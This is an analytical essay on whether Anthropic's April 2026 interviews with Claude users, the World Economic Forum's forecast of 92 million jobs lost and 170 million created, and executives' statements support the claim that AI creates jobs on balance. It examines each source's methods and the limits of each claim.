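# Reading Anthropic's April 2026 survey of Claude users as a sign of net job creation

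## The survey, the hopeful reading of it, and the terms of the dispute

Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century over whether labour-saving machines reduce or increase the number of jobs in an economy. The argument now extends to office work, because AI models such as Anthropic's Claude can write, program and analyse documents. In the spring of 2026, a very large set of interviews with Claude's users became part of the debate. Some commentators saw the interviews as a good sign for employment and, combining them with a jobs forecast and surveys of employers, concluded that AI creates more jobs than it destroys.

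*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, which Anthropic published on 22 April 2026, is based on interviews with 80,508 people who had personal Claude.ai accounts. Maxim Massenkoff led the analysis and wrote the post, and Saffron Huang led the interview project. An interviewing tool inside Claude.ai asked open-ended questions about the hopes and fears that AI raises. It did not ask directly about many of the things the post measures, so Massenkoff and Huang had Claude infer each person's occupation, career stage, productivity gains and worries about work from the answers. A fifth of the respondents voiced concern about losing work to AI. Among those who gave a clear indication of their productivity, the average rating was "substantially more productive", so both hopeful and anxious readers could find support in the post.

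### Jobs, tasks and net figures

A job is a paid position, and a task is one piece of the work it involves. An accountant's job might include reconciling ledgers, preparing tax returns and explaining the result to a client. Automation means that AI does a task in the person's place, while augmentation means that AI helps the person do it. In practice the two are hard to separate. One accountant in the interviews had built a tool that cut a financing task from two hours to 15 minutes, which helped the accountant but also removed an hour and 45 minutes of human work. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported in January that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs, based on a sample from two million Claude conversations, which cannot show what employers did with the hours saved.

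Displacement is the loss of a job, or of much of the work in it, because a machine now does that work. Gross job creation is the total number of new jobs in a period. Net job creation is that total minus the jobs lost in the same period and population.

Suppose a country gains 500,000 jobs and loses 420,000 in one year. Gross job creation is 500,000 and net job creation is 80,000. Suppose also that AI caused 50,000 of the gains and 120,000 of the losses. AI's net contribution is then minus 70,000, even though the country added jobs overall. The claim that AI creates jobs on balance is about AI's net contribution, but a national employment total shows only the overall gain of 80,000.

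### The hopeful argument

Rod Martin made the hopeful case in a post of late April 2026. This report only outlines the post because its text was not available. Martin and others who took the same view cited the survey alongside the World Economic Forum's forecast of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created, and surveys of chief executives' hiring plans. They argued that AI replaces tasks rather than people and makes human accountability more valuable. Accountability here means being the person who must answer for a result, by law, contract, licence or position.

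Reconstructed as five premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. The survey shows people gaining from AI at work.
2. Forecasts show more jobs created than lost.
3. Chief executives plan to hire.
4. AI replaces tasks, not people.
5. Human accountability gains value.

Therefore AI creates jobs on balance.

The argument depends heavily on the forecast, because only the forecast concerns a net number. The survey is about what individuals experience, and the hiring plans are about what one group of employers intends. Even if the point about tasks were true without exception, it would mean only that no jobs are displaced, and the net figure would be zero until something else added jobs. Accountability could add them, but only if employers came to want more accountable people than before, rather than paying the existing ones better. So every premise could be true in some form and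 the conclusion could still be false.

Other writers made parts of the same case that year. Lisa Cohen, who teaches organisational behaviour at McGill University, argued in the university's *AI replaces tasks, not entire jobs* (2026) that AI eliminates tasks but not whole jobs. She added that people will have to decide what to do with the tasks and jobs that remain, which leaves employers free to make cuts. A commentary of 22 May in Fortune (2026) combined the point about tasks with the one about human judgement. In its example, AI takes over a financial analyst's routine synthesis, while the analyst's ability to interpret the numbers and credibility to guide a board through an uncertain decision become more valuable.

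David George, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more combative in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. He argued from economic history that cheap energy put whalers and woodchoppers out of business but also led to plastics, and that each dominant sector of the economy has given way to a larger one. This argument is about the size of the economy and needs a further step to support a conclusion about the number of jobs. George's firm also makes its money by investing in technology companies.

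All of these writers fit into camps described by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The "excited" camp expects AI to produce a large economic surplus and, with it, more demand for work that people want other people to do. The "alarmed" camp worries that advanced systems will do some jobs from end to end, and that competition from firms built around AI will speed this up. The "patient" camp thinks that unreliable models and slow change inside companies will hold adoption back. This view matters for reading the evidence because, if it is right, employment could stay stable for years without AI having created any jobs.

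### Whether the survey shows people gaining

The claim about gains holds for many respondents. They described faster work and, slightly more often, scope gains, meaning AI let them do kinds of work they could not do before. One respondent who drove deliveries for a living was setting up an online retail business with Claude's help, and another, who worked in landscaping, was making a music app.

Massenkoff and Huang acknowledge the survey's limits. Their respondents were active Claude users willing to take a survey, who are more likely than others to have found the product useful. About 42 per cent gave no clear indication about productivity. Respondents said who received the gains in only about a quarter of the interviews. Most of those who did named themselves, but the share was 80 per cent among senior professionals and 60 per cent among people early in their careers. The post can support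 a narrower premise, that many active users of Claude describe gains from it and that the experienced ones more often keep those gains.

The gains that users reported are weaker evidence for net job creation than they appear in the hopeful argument. Anthropic also coded each interview for perceived job threat, meaning whether the respondent described AI as already replacing their role or likely to do so soon. Among respondents whom AI had not slowed down, perceived threat rose steadily with the size of the speed-up. The same speed-up that helps a worker this year can also make them worry about losing their job next year.

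### How others read the same interviews

Much of the coverage put that fear first. *The AI workplace paradox* (2026), a press report of 24 April, presented workers as taking up tools that might replace them. In it, Thomas Randall, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, said that the large institutional studies by Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum estimate what share of tasks AI could in theory perform, while Anthropic asked people about their present experience. Randall also thought that workers who gain new abilities relate to AI more positively than those who do their old job faster. He may be right, though Anthropic's post breaks down perceived job threat by speed and not by scope.

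In the same article Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, raised a worry that the hopeful argument does not address. Beginners learn by doing documentation, basic coding and routine analysis, which are also the tasks most open to AI. A company that automates them has less reason to hire beginners, and may notice only years later that it lacks mid-level experts. "What you begin to lose is not the job," Gogia said. "It is the path into the job." This can happen without any dismissals. By November, some evidence from companies supported the worry. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), interviewees at 58 firms that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

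The press report also made the survey sound gloomier than it was. It described the fifth of respondents who were worried as people who noted that automation was taking over their job or parts of it. According to Anthropic's post, some of them did note this, while others worried in more general terms, for instance about junior positions.

The most quotable reading, that the biggest winners are the most afraid, contains a similar error. Werner, in *AI & the Economy*, called this a paradox at the heart of the AI revolution. But the finding concerns only speed, and the curve is U-shaped, so people whom AI had slowed down were also more likely to feel threatened. They included artists and writers who found the tools too rigid for their work but still expected them to flood the market. Eberly's label in *Increased AI Exposure Is Changing Perceptions of Job Security and Productivity*, "efficiency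 anxiety", fits the evidence better. The Decoder's *Claude survey* led with the new abilities, put creative workers' discontent second, and warned that the sample has a significant bias.

In another Anthropic survey, The Decoder reported, the heaviest users of Claude were the most optimistic and believed that their skills were gaining value, while early-career workers worried most. The optimism of heavy users is at odds with the picture of workers who gain from AI but fear it, though both surveys' results can be true because heavy use is different from a large speed-up. Early-career workers were uneasy in both surveys.

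People's expectations for their own work and for the economy are also correlated. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed American adults and Anthropic's own staff for *The AI expectations gap*, which appeared in October 2026. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. These beliefs about the future show only that the workers who expect to lose the most work to AI do not generally expect the labour market to make up for it.

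### Amodei's forecast and the softer tone of May 2026

The hopeful readers were arguing against a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which ran the survey. He spent much of 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He also warned repeatedly that unemployment could reach 20 per cent within five years. Owens, in *Is AI going to lead to 20% unemployment*, contrasted this with the position that Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, took at a conference in Washington in April 2026. The 20 per cent figure covers the whole labour market and takes any new jobs into account, whereas the figure for entry-level work refers only to displacement in one part of that market.

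On 5 May 2026, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei described a milder mechanism. He said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the 10 per cent that people still do expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg connects this to two ideas that Amodei invoked. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest component limits the speed of a system, so the human part of the work remains the bottleneck. The Jevons paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. In the same way, cheaper legal services might attract so many new clients that the world needs more lawyers.

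Whether higher productivity creates jobs depends on how much demand grows. If each member of a ten-person team becomes ten times as productive, the team can do what a hundred people did before. All ten keep their jobs if customers want ten times as much work, but two people are enough if customers want only twice as much. The team grows only if demand rises more than tenfold.

Amodei did not claim that it would. He said that companies can choose between doing the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with the same resources, which takes creativity. He also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy enough to cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg objects on similar grounds that markets need time to find new demand and workers need time to retrain, so the new jobs may come too late for the people who lost the old ones. The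 new jobs may also go to other people. For example, a larger market for legal services benefits the partners of a big firm but doesn't help a first-year associate whose document review work has disappeared.

Three weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further. At a bank's conference in Sydney on 26 May, he called a global "jobs apocalypse" unlikely. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he thought his company had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had.

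Fortune (2026) reported the same day that both men were admitting they had been wrong, and Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* gave the same account. This is accurate for Altman but too strong for Amodei, because the remarks these accounts rely on describe how jobs might survive without withdrawing anything he had said before. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* exaggerated the reversal further by giving his old forecast as half of all white-collar jobs, when it covered only entry-level ones.

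Anthropic as a company did not change sides either. In the week of Altman's speech, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) covered this contrast. In June, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) still discussed the possibility that AI could become a general substitute for human labour. In July, the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory told Fortune (2026) that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. A forecast for one year and a warning about a longer period can both be sincere, and anyone who quotes a single Anthropic source as the company's view is choosing among several.

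Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics offered a commercial explanation for the new tone. Business Chief cited unnamed analysts who thought talk of mass unemployment had become a liability with pension funds and might invite regulators to interfere. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) cited a surge in consumer hostility to AI as another reason. Lichtenberg left open whether Amodei had changed his mind on new evidence or the old framing had become too damaging for a company in a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

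Explanations of this kind fit the earlier warnings equally well. In February, a commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that fear of job losses served the AI companies, because it came from chief executives who had taken billions of dollars from investors without the returns to justify them. A product that can replace half an office is worth a great deal. If alarm and reassurance can both help to raise money, the speakers' motives are a reason to discount both and look at the evidence on jobs.

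## What the survey measured and whether it bears on the number of jobs

Huang's team asked Claude users about their hopes and fears for any part of life. Some months later, Massenkoff drew the economic findings from the same transcripts. The hopeful argument starts from what users told Anthropic about their working lives, but much of the survey's weakness as evidence about employment comes from its reliance on conversations that did not focus on jobs.

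### The interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct conversational interviews. Anthropic had already tested the tool on 1,250 professionals, most of them from the general workforce, with smaller groups of scientists and creative workers. The December interviews covered 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic published the first account of the responses, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, in March 2026.

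Interviewer worked through a set list of questions and made up its own follow-ups. It asked what AI would do for the respondent if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against the vision or against what they valued. None of these three questions mentions work, so people who talked about their jobs did so because their jobs came to mind or because a follow-up led there. Open questions are good for finding out what matters to people, and in the March write-up, concern about jobs and the economy predicted a respondent's overall feeling about AI better than any other concern. But if a respondent never mentioned losing work, it is hard to tell whether they felt safe or spent the conversation on something else, such as a sick parent.

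Interviewer asked about hopes before fears, and Huang's team accept that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive.

### From transcripts to percentages

The researchers quantified the conversations using classifiers, which were prompts that told Claude to read a transcript and assign it a category or score. Claude inferred occupation from passing mentions of a line of work, and it could infer career stage for only about half of the respondents. It assessed perceived job threat by looking for direct quotes in which people described a risk to their own role.

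Claude rated respondents' change in productivity on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means "less productive", 2 means no change, and 3 to 7 are all gains. It gave a 5 to a respondent who did four hours' work in half the time, and a 7 to one who took four or five days to build a website that used to take months. The average of 5.1 is therefore a substantial gain, but readers will misjudge it if they assume that 4 is neutral, as it is on most seven-point scales. On the separate scale for speed, 4 does mean no change, while 1 is much slower and 7 is much faster.

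The headline figure also depends on what the classifier looks for. In the March write-up, 22.3 per cent of respondents had a concern about jobs and the economy, a category that includes inequality and stagnant wages, and 18 per cent discussed economic displacement as a harm. In Anthropic's April post, one fifth were concerned about displacement of any kind. All three figures include people who worried about other people's jobs but not their own.

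### How Anthropic measures exposure

Massenkoff and Huang wanted to know whether the people who felt threatened were the ones whose work Claude already does, so they compared perceived job threat with observed exposure. Massenkoff and the economist Peter McCrory had built that measure for a separate Anthropic paper earlier in 2026. They did it in five steps:

1. They took the tasks of about 800 occupations from O*NET, a US database that lists what people in each job do.
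2. They gave each task a feasibility rating from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task rates 1 if a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude, could at least double its speed unaided, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 if neither applies.
3. They counted a feasible task as covered if it turned up often enough in work-related use of Claude.
4. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude carries out in an automated way and half weight to tasks where it helps a person.
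5. They averaged the results for each occupation, weighting every task by the share of working time it takes up.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends 40 per cent of the week on data entry that Claude automates, 30 per cent on letters that Claude helps to draft, and 30 per cent on phone calls that don't involve Claude. The bookkeeper's exposure is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.55, or 55 per cent. This does not mean that 55 per cent of bookkeepers, or any at all, will lose their jobs.

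Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers have 67 per cent. Thirty per cent of American workers have an exposure of zero, among them cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. In computer and mathematical occupations as a group, the feasibility rating is 94 per cent, but Claude covers only 33 per cent. Massenkoff and McCrory also never saw Claude authorise drug refills for pharmacies, a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully feasible. They attribute such gaps to the limits of the models, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks.

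The measure suits its purpose and is better than feasibility alone, which includes much work that nobody yet gives to AI. But it depends on one company's data, so it misses, for example, a call centre that runs on a competitor's model. The task lists also describe American jobs, while only about 23,000 of the interviews came from North America. As a check, Massenkoff and McCrory compared exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. They found what they call a slight relationship, with projected growth 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure.

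### Who felt threatened

Perceived job threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. The fitted line therefore puts perceived threat 6.5 points higher in an occupation with 60 per cent exposure than in one with 10 per cent. Among 1,000 respondents from each occupation, about 65 more in the more exposed one would say their own role was disappearing or soon would. Respondents in the top quarter of exposure mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the bottom quarter.

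Users in the top quarter of exposure described a threat to their own job three times as often as those in the bottom quarter, but the rates were probably low in both. On the fitted line, even programmers are less than 10 percentage points above occupations with no exposure. If the gap between the two quarters was also under 10 points, then fewer than about 15 per cent of the top quarter described such a threat. This is a rough calculation from a straight line, but it suggests that most users in the exposed occupations did not volunteer that AI was taking their job, which a hopeful reader can fairly point out.

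In the March write-up, by contrast, worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across job categories. The most likely explanation is that Huang's team counted worries about displacement in general and compared broad categories such as freelancers and employees, while Massenkoff counted worries about a person's own role and compared detailed occupations. People everywhere worry about AI's effect on work in general, but programmers have more reason than primary school teachers to worry about their own jobs.

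Massenkoff and Huang take the correlation as a sign that people are broadly aware of where AI is spreading. That seems right, but the correlation supports little beyond that. Users can know which tasks Claude does and still be wrong about what employers will do next. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, though hiring of young workers into them may have slowed.

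### What users gained

The April productivity findings come from several groups of respondents, and quoting them without naming the groups makes them sound more general than they are.

| Finding | Figure | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| No clear indication about productivity | 42% | All respondents |
| Average productivity rating | 5.1 out of 7 | Respondents who gave a clear indication |
| Gain in scope | 48% | Respondents who explicitly mentioned productivity effects |
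| Gain in speed | 40% | Respondents who explicitly mentioned productivity effects |
| Senior professionals naming themselves as beneficiaries | 80% | Senior professionals who said who benefited |
| Early-career workers naming themselves as beneficiaries | 60% | Early-career workers who said who benefited |
| Employers or clients asking for and getting more work | 10% | Respondents who said who benefited, about a quarter of interviews |

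A quarter of the interviews is about 20,000 people. Claude could infer career stage for only half of all respondents, so the comparison between senior and early-career workers may draw on roughly 10,000. That is plenty for a comparison, but it includes only people who happened to bring the matter up, which is a bigger concern than the sample size.

Several findings favour the hopeful reading. Gains in scope were more common than gains in speed, and a person who can do new kinds of work may be able to sell it. Massenkoff and Huang found the largest productivity gains in management occupations, where most respondents were entrepreneurs building a business with Claude. People in some of the lowest-paid jobs also reported large gains. In the March write-up, 47 per cent of independent workers, such as entrepreneurs, small business owners and people with side projects, described economic benefits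 they had already had from AI, compared with 14 per cent of people employed by institutions. Among employees with a side project, the figure was 58 per cent. One respondent in Chile had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years and had touched a computer two or three times before going into business with AI's help.

So the first premise is true of many active users, but the users with the biggest speed-ups were also among the most worried. Massenkoff and Huang suggest that people may grow less certain of their role's future as their tasks take less time.

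Occupation could explain part of this pattern. Programmers work in the most exposed occupation and also describe some of the largest time savings, so the respondents with the biggest speed-ups may simply include a lot of programmers. The published comparison groups people only by speed-up, so it cannot show whether this is the case. Occupation is a harder explanation to apply to the other end of the U-shaped curve, made up of artists, writers and others whom AI had slowed down.

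Some users also felt they had lost the gains. A freelance software engineer in France told Interviewer that the ratio of work to rest had not changed, and that one had to run faster and faster to stay in place. A software developer complained that project managers had started assigning harder tickets once AI arrived. In the March write-up, 50 per cent of respondents mentioned time-saving as a benefit, and 18 per cent, nearly all speaking from experience, mentioned illusory productivity as a harm.

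### Why the answers do not add up to a number of jobs

To attribute a change in the number of jobs to AI, an economist needs a count of jobs before and after, and an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without AI. Anthropic's interviews cover one week and record individuals' answers rather than payroll data. None of the published measures counts people hired or dismissed.

A few respondents described getting or losing a job. A technical support specialist in the United States said their company had laid them off in May because it wanted to replace them with an AI system. A respondent in Ukraine learned the programming language C# and the database language SQL with Claude's help, then got a junior position at an IT company. Neither account shows whether the total number of jobs changed. The Ukrainian company had a vacancy and might have hired someone else if this applicant hadn't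 learned to program. Claude changed who got the job but may not have affected whether the job existed. The American company may or may not have spent what it saved on staff elsewhere.

In the March write-up of the interviews, 19 per cent of respondents said they had seen economic empowerment from AI at first hand, and 4 per cent said the same of economic displacement. These figures are the closest the interviews come to weighing economic gains against losses, but their ratio of almost five to one is not a ratio of jobs. First-hand experience includes things a respondent observed, so three colleagues who watched the same dismissal could each count towards the 4 per cent. Empowerment includes launching an app, which need not employ anybody. Someone who lost a job to AI and then avoided it would be unlikely to appear among Claude's active users. The write-up also describes this as the most speculative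 pair of hopes and fears it examined. Of the 18 per cent of respondents who raised displacement, most (14 per cent of all respondents) were anticipating it.

Scope gains are the best evidence for net job creation, but they can also accompany job losses. A baker might learn to build a website with Claude. If she would otherwise have paid a web designer, the designer has lost a commission, and enough lost commissions will put a designer somewhere out of work. If she could never have afforded a designer, nobody has lost anything, and she may hire an assistant if online orders pick up. In both cases she would tell Interviewer that she can now do something she couldn't do before, and the classifier would record the same scope gain. One respondent in the April post said that a social media manager would have been over budget, which is closer to the second case, but most of the quotations don't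 show whether the respondent would otherwise have paid someone.

The same goes for scope gains inside a company. A marketing manager who starts doing her own data analysis may make the firm's analyst unnecessary, or may win so much new business that the firm hires more analysts. The outcome depends on how much demand for the firm's work grows, and her account of her own abilities contains no information about that.

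Many of the new businesses that respondents had in mind were small by design, so they are a less certain source of jobs than they might seem. For 8.7 per cent of respondents, the main hope was what Huang's team call entrepreneurship, which they describe partly as working alone with the capacity of a team. In Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia, where that hope was strongest, they found people treating AI as a way to start up "without the funding, hiring, or infrastructure" that a business normally needs. A business of this kind employs its founder, which raises the number of people in work if the founder was out of work before, but not if the founder already had a job and kept it.

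Massenkoff and Huang do not claim that their findings measure the number of jobs. They warn that the respondents were self-selected, that users of personal accounts may be more likely to see the benefits as their own, and that Claude's guesses about occupation and career stage could be wrong. They want structured surveys with direct questions to confirm the results.

### What later surveys found when they asked directly

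Anthropic started such a survey on the day it published the April post. *Announcing the Anthropic Economic Index Survey* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan to invite a small random group of Claude users every month and ask them which tasks they were handing to AI, what changes they saw in hiring and roles, and what they expected over the next year. Anthropic reported the first results in June 2026. The researchers linked about 9,700 respondents to samples of their Claude sessions, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

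When asked directly, far more people reported gains than in the interviews, with 86 per cent reporting gains in speed, 82 per cent in scope and 69 per cent in quality. Scope came first in the interviews, where people chose what to talk about, perhaps because a new ability is more interesting to describe than faster work. Speed was slightly ahead when people were asked directly, so the hopeful case can't safely rest on scope gains being more common.

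Another 27 per cent reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Those savings are lost business for whoever used to sell the services, who may not use Claude at all. This is the clearest sign in any of Anthropic's surveys that one person's gain can be another's loss of work, although nobody has estimated how many jobs it represents.

Ten per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, which is slightly below the normal annual rate of job loss in the United States. Only 38 per cent of that group, or about 4 per cent of the whole sample, gave AI as the reason. Respondents were more pessimistic about junior colleagues, with over a third putting the chance of one losing their job in the next year above 60 per cent.

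The survey's finding about optimists is based on how people use Claude, not how much, although The Decoder called these optimists the heaviest users. For each respondent, the researchers calculated the share of sessions in which Claude completed a task with little or no input from the user. People with a higher share were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning at work.

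Several things could reconcile this optimism with the fears that users with the largest speedups expressed in the interviews. Someone who delegates whole tasks may feel more like a manager than like a worker AI is catching up with. A person can also expect AI to improve their pay next year and still believe that it will eventually replace their role. Or people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to it. The researchers tried to account for this by adjusting for how long each person had used Claude.ai, which barely changed the results, but they do not rule it out. Their sample also leans heavily towards people with reason for confidence. About 30 per cent worked in computer and mathematical occupations, against 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women.

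*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) includes people who don't use AI. It reports on 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed online in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, and 64 per cent were worried about it. Only a fifth of Claude users voiced that concern in the same winter, but much of the gap is due to method. YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms, and the researchers counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Claude users had to raise the subject themselves when they spoke to Interviewer. Even among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent were worried when they saw job loss on a list. The fifth is therefore better understood as the share of users who had the fear near the front of their minds.

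Among people who did not use AI, 70 per cent were worried. The researchers suggest that experience may reassure people, either because they learn to use AI alongside their own skills or because they discover how often it fails. But they also note that the heaviest users tend to be early adopters, who are more relaxed about new technology in general. The 54 per cent is also hard to read as good news because someone whom AI has already put out of work cannot be using it at work every day. Worry also rose with education, and was nearly 10 points higher among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education. This fits the pattern of exposure in the interviews.

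Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of *The AI expectations gap*, describes that study's design. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026, and Anthropic asked 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. On average, employed Americans expected AI to be able to do 28 per cent of their working hours by 2030, and the staff expected 75 per cent. Sacher and colleagues found that over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

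The two groups differed widely about how far AI will go, but in both, people's expectations for their own work were related to their expectations for unemployment in much the same way. The researchers concluded that the groups did not seem to hold different theories of the labour market. When they put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median American's beliefs implied economic growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 per cent. Either rate would be a boom by recent American standards. A person's answers can therefore imply rapid growth even if that person doesn't expect it to keep everyone in work.

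Other polls have found the same combination of expectations. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. People in other countries hold similar views. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that result from a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries.

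These are opinions about the future, and the public has no special knowledge of it. They matter here because the hopeful argument starts from a survey of opinion, and when pollsters ask people about jobs in general, the answers tend to be pessimistic. In *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, 42 per cent of respondents saw AI as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, 28 per cent saw an opportunity to improve them, and 24 per cent thought the effects would probably even out. That question combines availability with quality, so somebody who expects fewer but better jobs has no obvious answer to choose.

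## The forecast of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created

*The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), from the World Economic Forum, forecasts that 92 million jobs will be lost and 170 million created worldwide between 2025 and 2030, a net gain of 78 million. The Forum, which holds the annual meeting in Davos, bases this forecast on a survey it runs every two or three years, asking large companies which jobs they expect to grow and which to shrink. Hopeful readers rely on the forecast for a net number and quote it correctly, but it combines the effects of many changes in the world economy, and the Forum attributes fewer than 2 million of the 78 million jobs to AI.

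### How the Forum made the forecast

Between May and September 2024, the World Economic Forum collected 1,043 responses from companies in 55 economies. Together the companies employed more than 14.1 million people. The respondents were chief executives or heads of personnel, training or strategy. According to its notes on method, the Forum aimed for companies with at least 500 employees and left out small businesses and informal work.

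Respondents could name up to five main roles they expected to grow, five they expected to shrink and five they expected to stay stable. They could also name five roles that were small but strategically important and growing. They then estimated what share of their workforce each group made up and how much it would grow or shrink. For each role, the Forum averaged the answers, counting "stable" as zero. It then multiplied the result by the number of employees in that occupation worldwide, using figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency.

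Suppose 100 companies report how they expect their number of warehouse supervisors to change. Forty expect to employ 20 per cent more, 20 expect to employ 10 per cent fewer, and 40 expect no change. If all the companies count equally, which is simpler than the Forum's own weighting, job creation averages 8 per cent and displacement 2 per cent. If there are 10 million warehouse supervisors worldwide, that means 800,000 jobs created, 200,000 displaced and a net gain of 600,000.

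The ILO's figures by occupation do not cover China, so the Forum scaled them up, assuming that China has the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world. This gave a total of 2.76 billion employees. The survey produced enough answers to make forecasts for occupations employing 1.18 billion of them, so the Forum made no forecast for the other 1.58 billion.

The percentages in the forecast are shares of those 1.18 billion jobs. The 170 million new jobs are about 14 per cent and the 92 million displaced jobs about 8 per cent. The difference of 78 million is 6.6 per cent, which the World Economic Forum rounds to 7. Its press release also gave a figure of 22 per cent for "job disruption", which is the sum of the jobs created and displaced.

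Each employee of a surveyed company therefore represents about 84 workers in the forecast. The Forum warns that its conclusions cover only selected parts of the global workforce. The questionnaire may also have skewed the answers towards growth, because it had room for ten growing roles but only five shrinking ones.

### Where the new jobs are

The Forum asked employers about five broad causes of change: technology, the green transition, demography, economic uncertainty and geopolitics. The totals include all five.

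Farmworkers account for the largest gain, at 35 million jobs, equal to 45 per cent of the net gain. The Forum attributes this growth mainly to efforts to cut carbon emissions and adapt to climate change. This estimate is one of the less reliable parts of the forecast, because the Forum projected growth in a workforce of more than 200 million from a survey aimed at large companies, and few of the world's farms have 500 employees.

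The other occupations with the largest gains include delivery drivers, software developers, building workers, shop salespeople, food processing workers, nurses, waiters, teachers and care aides. Among all the occupations with the largest gains, the Forum found that technology stood out as a cause only for delivery drivers, software developers and nurses. For nurses, ageing populations were also a cause.

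The list looks much more technological when the Forum ranks occupations by percentage growth, with big data specialists, financial technology engineers, and AI and machine learning specialists at the top. But these occupations are small. Doubling one that employs half a million people would add half a million jobs, a seventieth of the gain the Forum expects for farmworkers.

### How much the Forum attributes to AI

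The World Economic Forum asked employers which trends would drive the job growth and decline they expected, and used the answers to estimate the effect of each of 21 trends. It estimated that AI and information processing would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. Before rounding, the net gain is 1.8 million, or 2.3 per cent of the overall net gain of 78 million. The Forum's full table of trends shows how small this is compared with the others.

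| Trend | Net change in jobs, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Broadening digital access | +9.9 million |
| Growing working-age populations | +9.1 million |
| Adapting to climate change | +5.5 million |
| More focus on labour and social issues | +5.2 million |
| Ageing and shrinking working-age populations | +3.8 million |
| Reducing carbon emissions | +3.1 million |
| Government subsidies and industrial policy | +2.8 million |
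| AI and information processing | +1.8 million |
| Slower economic growth | −1.6 million |
| Robots and autonomous systems | −4.8 million |

The category behind the 1.8 million covers big data and virtual reality as well as AI. Robots and autonomous systems are a separate category, with the largest net loss of any trend. Together the two categories show a net loss of 3 million jobs, so whether AI adds or removes jobs in this forecast depends on whether robots and autonomous systems, such as driverless lorries, count as AI.

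The net figures for all 21 trends add up to only about 42 million, so nearly half of the 78 million is not attributed to any particular trend. The Forum notes that some large occupations, such as van drivers and building workers, are growing for many reasons at once, which may partly explain the gap.

The estimates for each trend also depend on what managers believe is causing the changes in jobs. Suppose AI makes accounting cheaper and people spend the savings in restaurants. A restaurant chain that hires more waiters would attribute the hiring to good business rather than to AI. Similarly, a travel agency that loses customers to a rival with better AI might blame the economy. AI's real effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the Forum's figure.

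### How the totals became a forecast about AI

In September 2025, two partners at the venture capital firm Mayfield wrote in Fortune that the Forum expected 92 million jobs to be lost "due to AI" (Chaddha and Minevich, 2025, *Over the last decade, we’ve invested in over 20 unicorns*). They set this loss against the 170 million new jobs and concluded that technology always creates more jobs than it destroys. The Forum expected AI to displace 9 million jobs, so they overstated the losses from AI about tenfold. Crediting AI with all 170 million new jobs would likewise overstate its contribution about fifteenfold.

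Chaddha and Minevich also made an argument that does not depend on the Forum. Global unemployment was 5.1 per cent in 1991 and 4.89 per cent in 2024, after three decades of new technology. This is good evidence that computers and the internet did not cause lasting mass unemployment worldwide. It is much weaker evidence about AI, which may be able to do a wider range of work, and the figures don't separate the effect of technology from everything else that changed in those decades.

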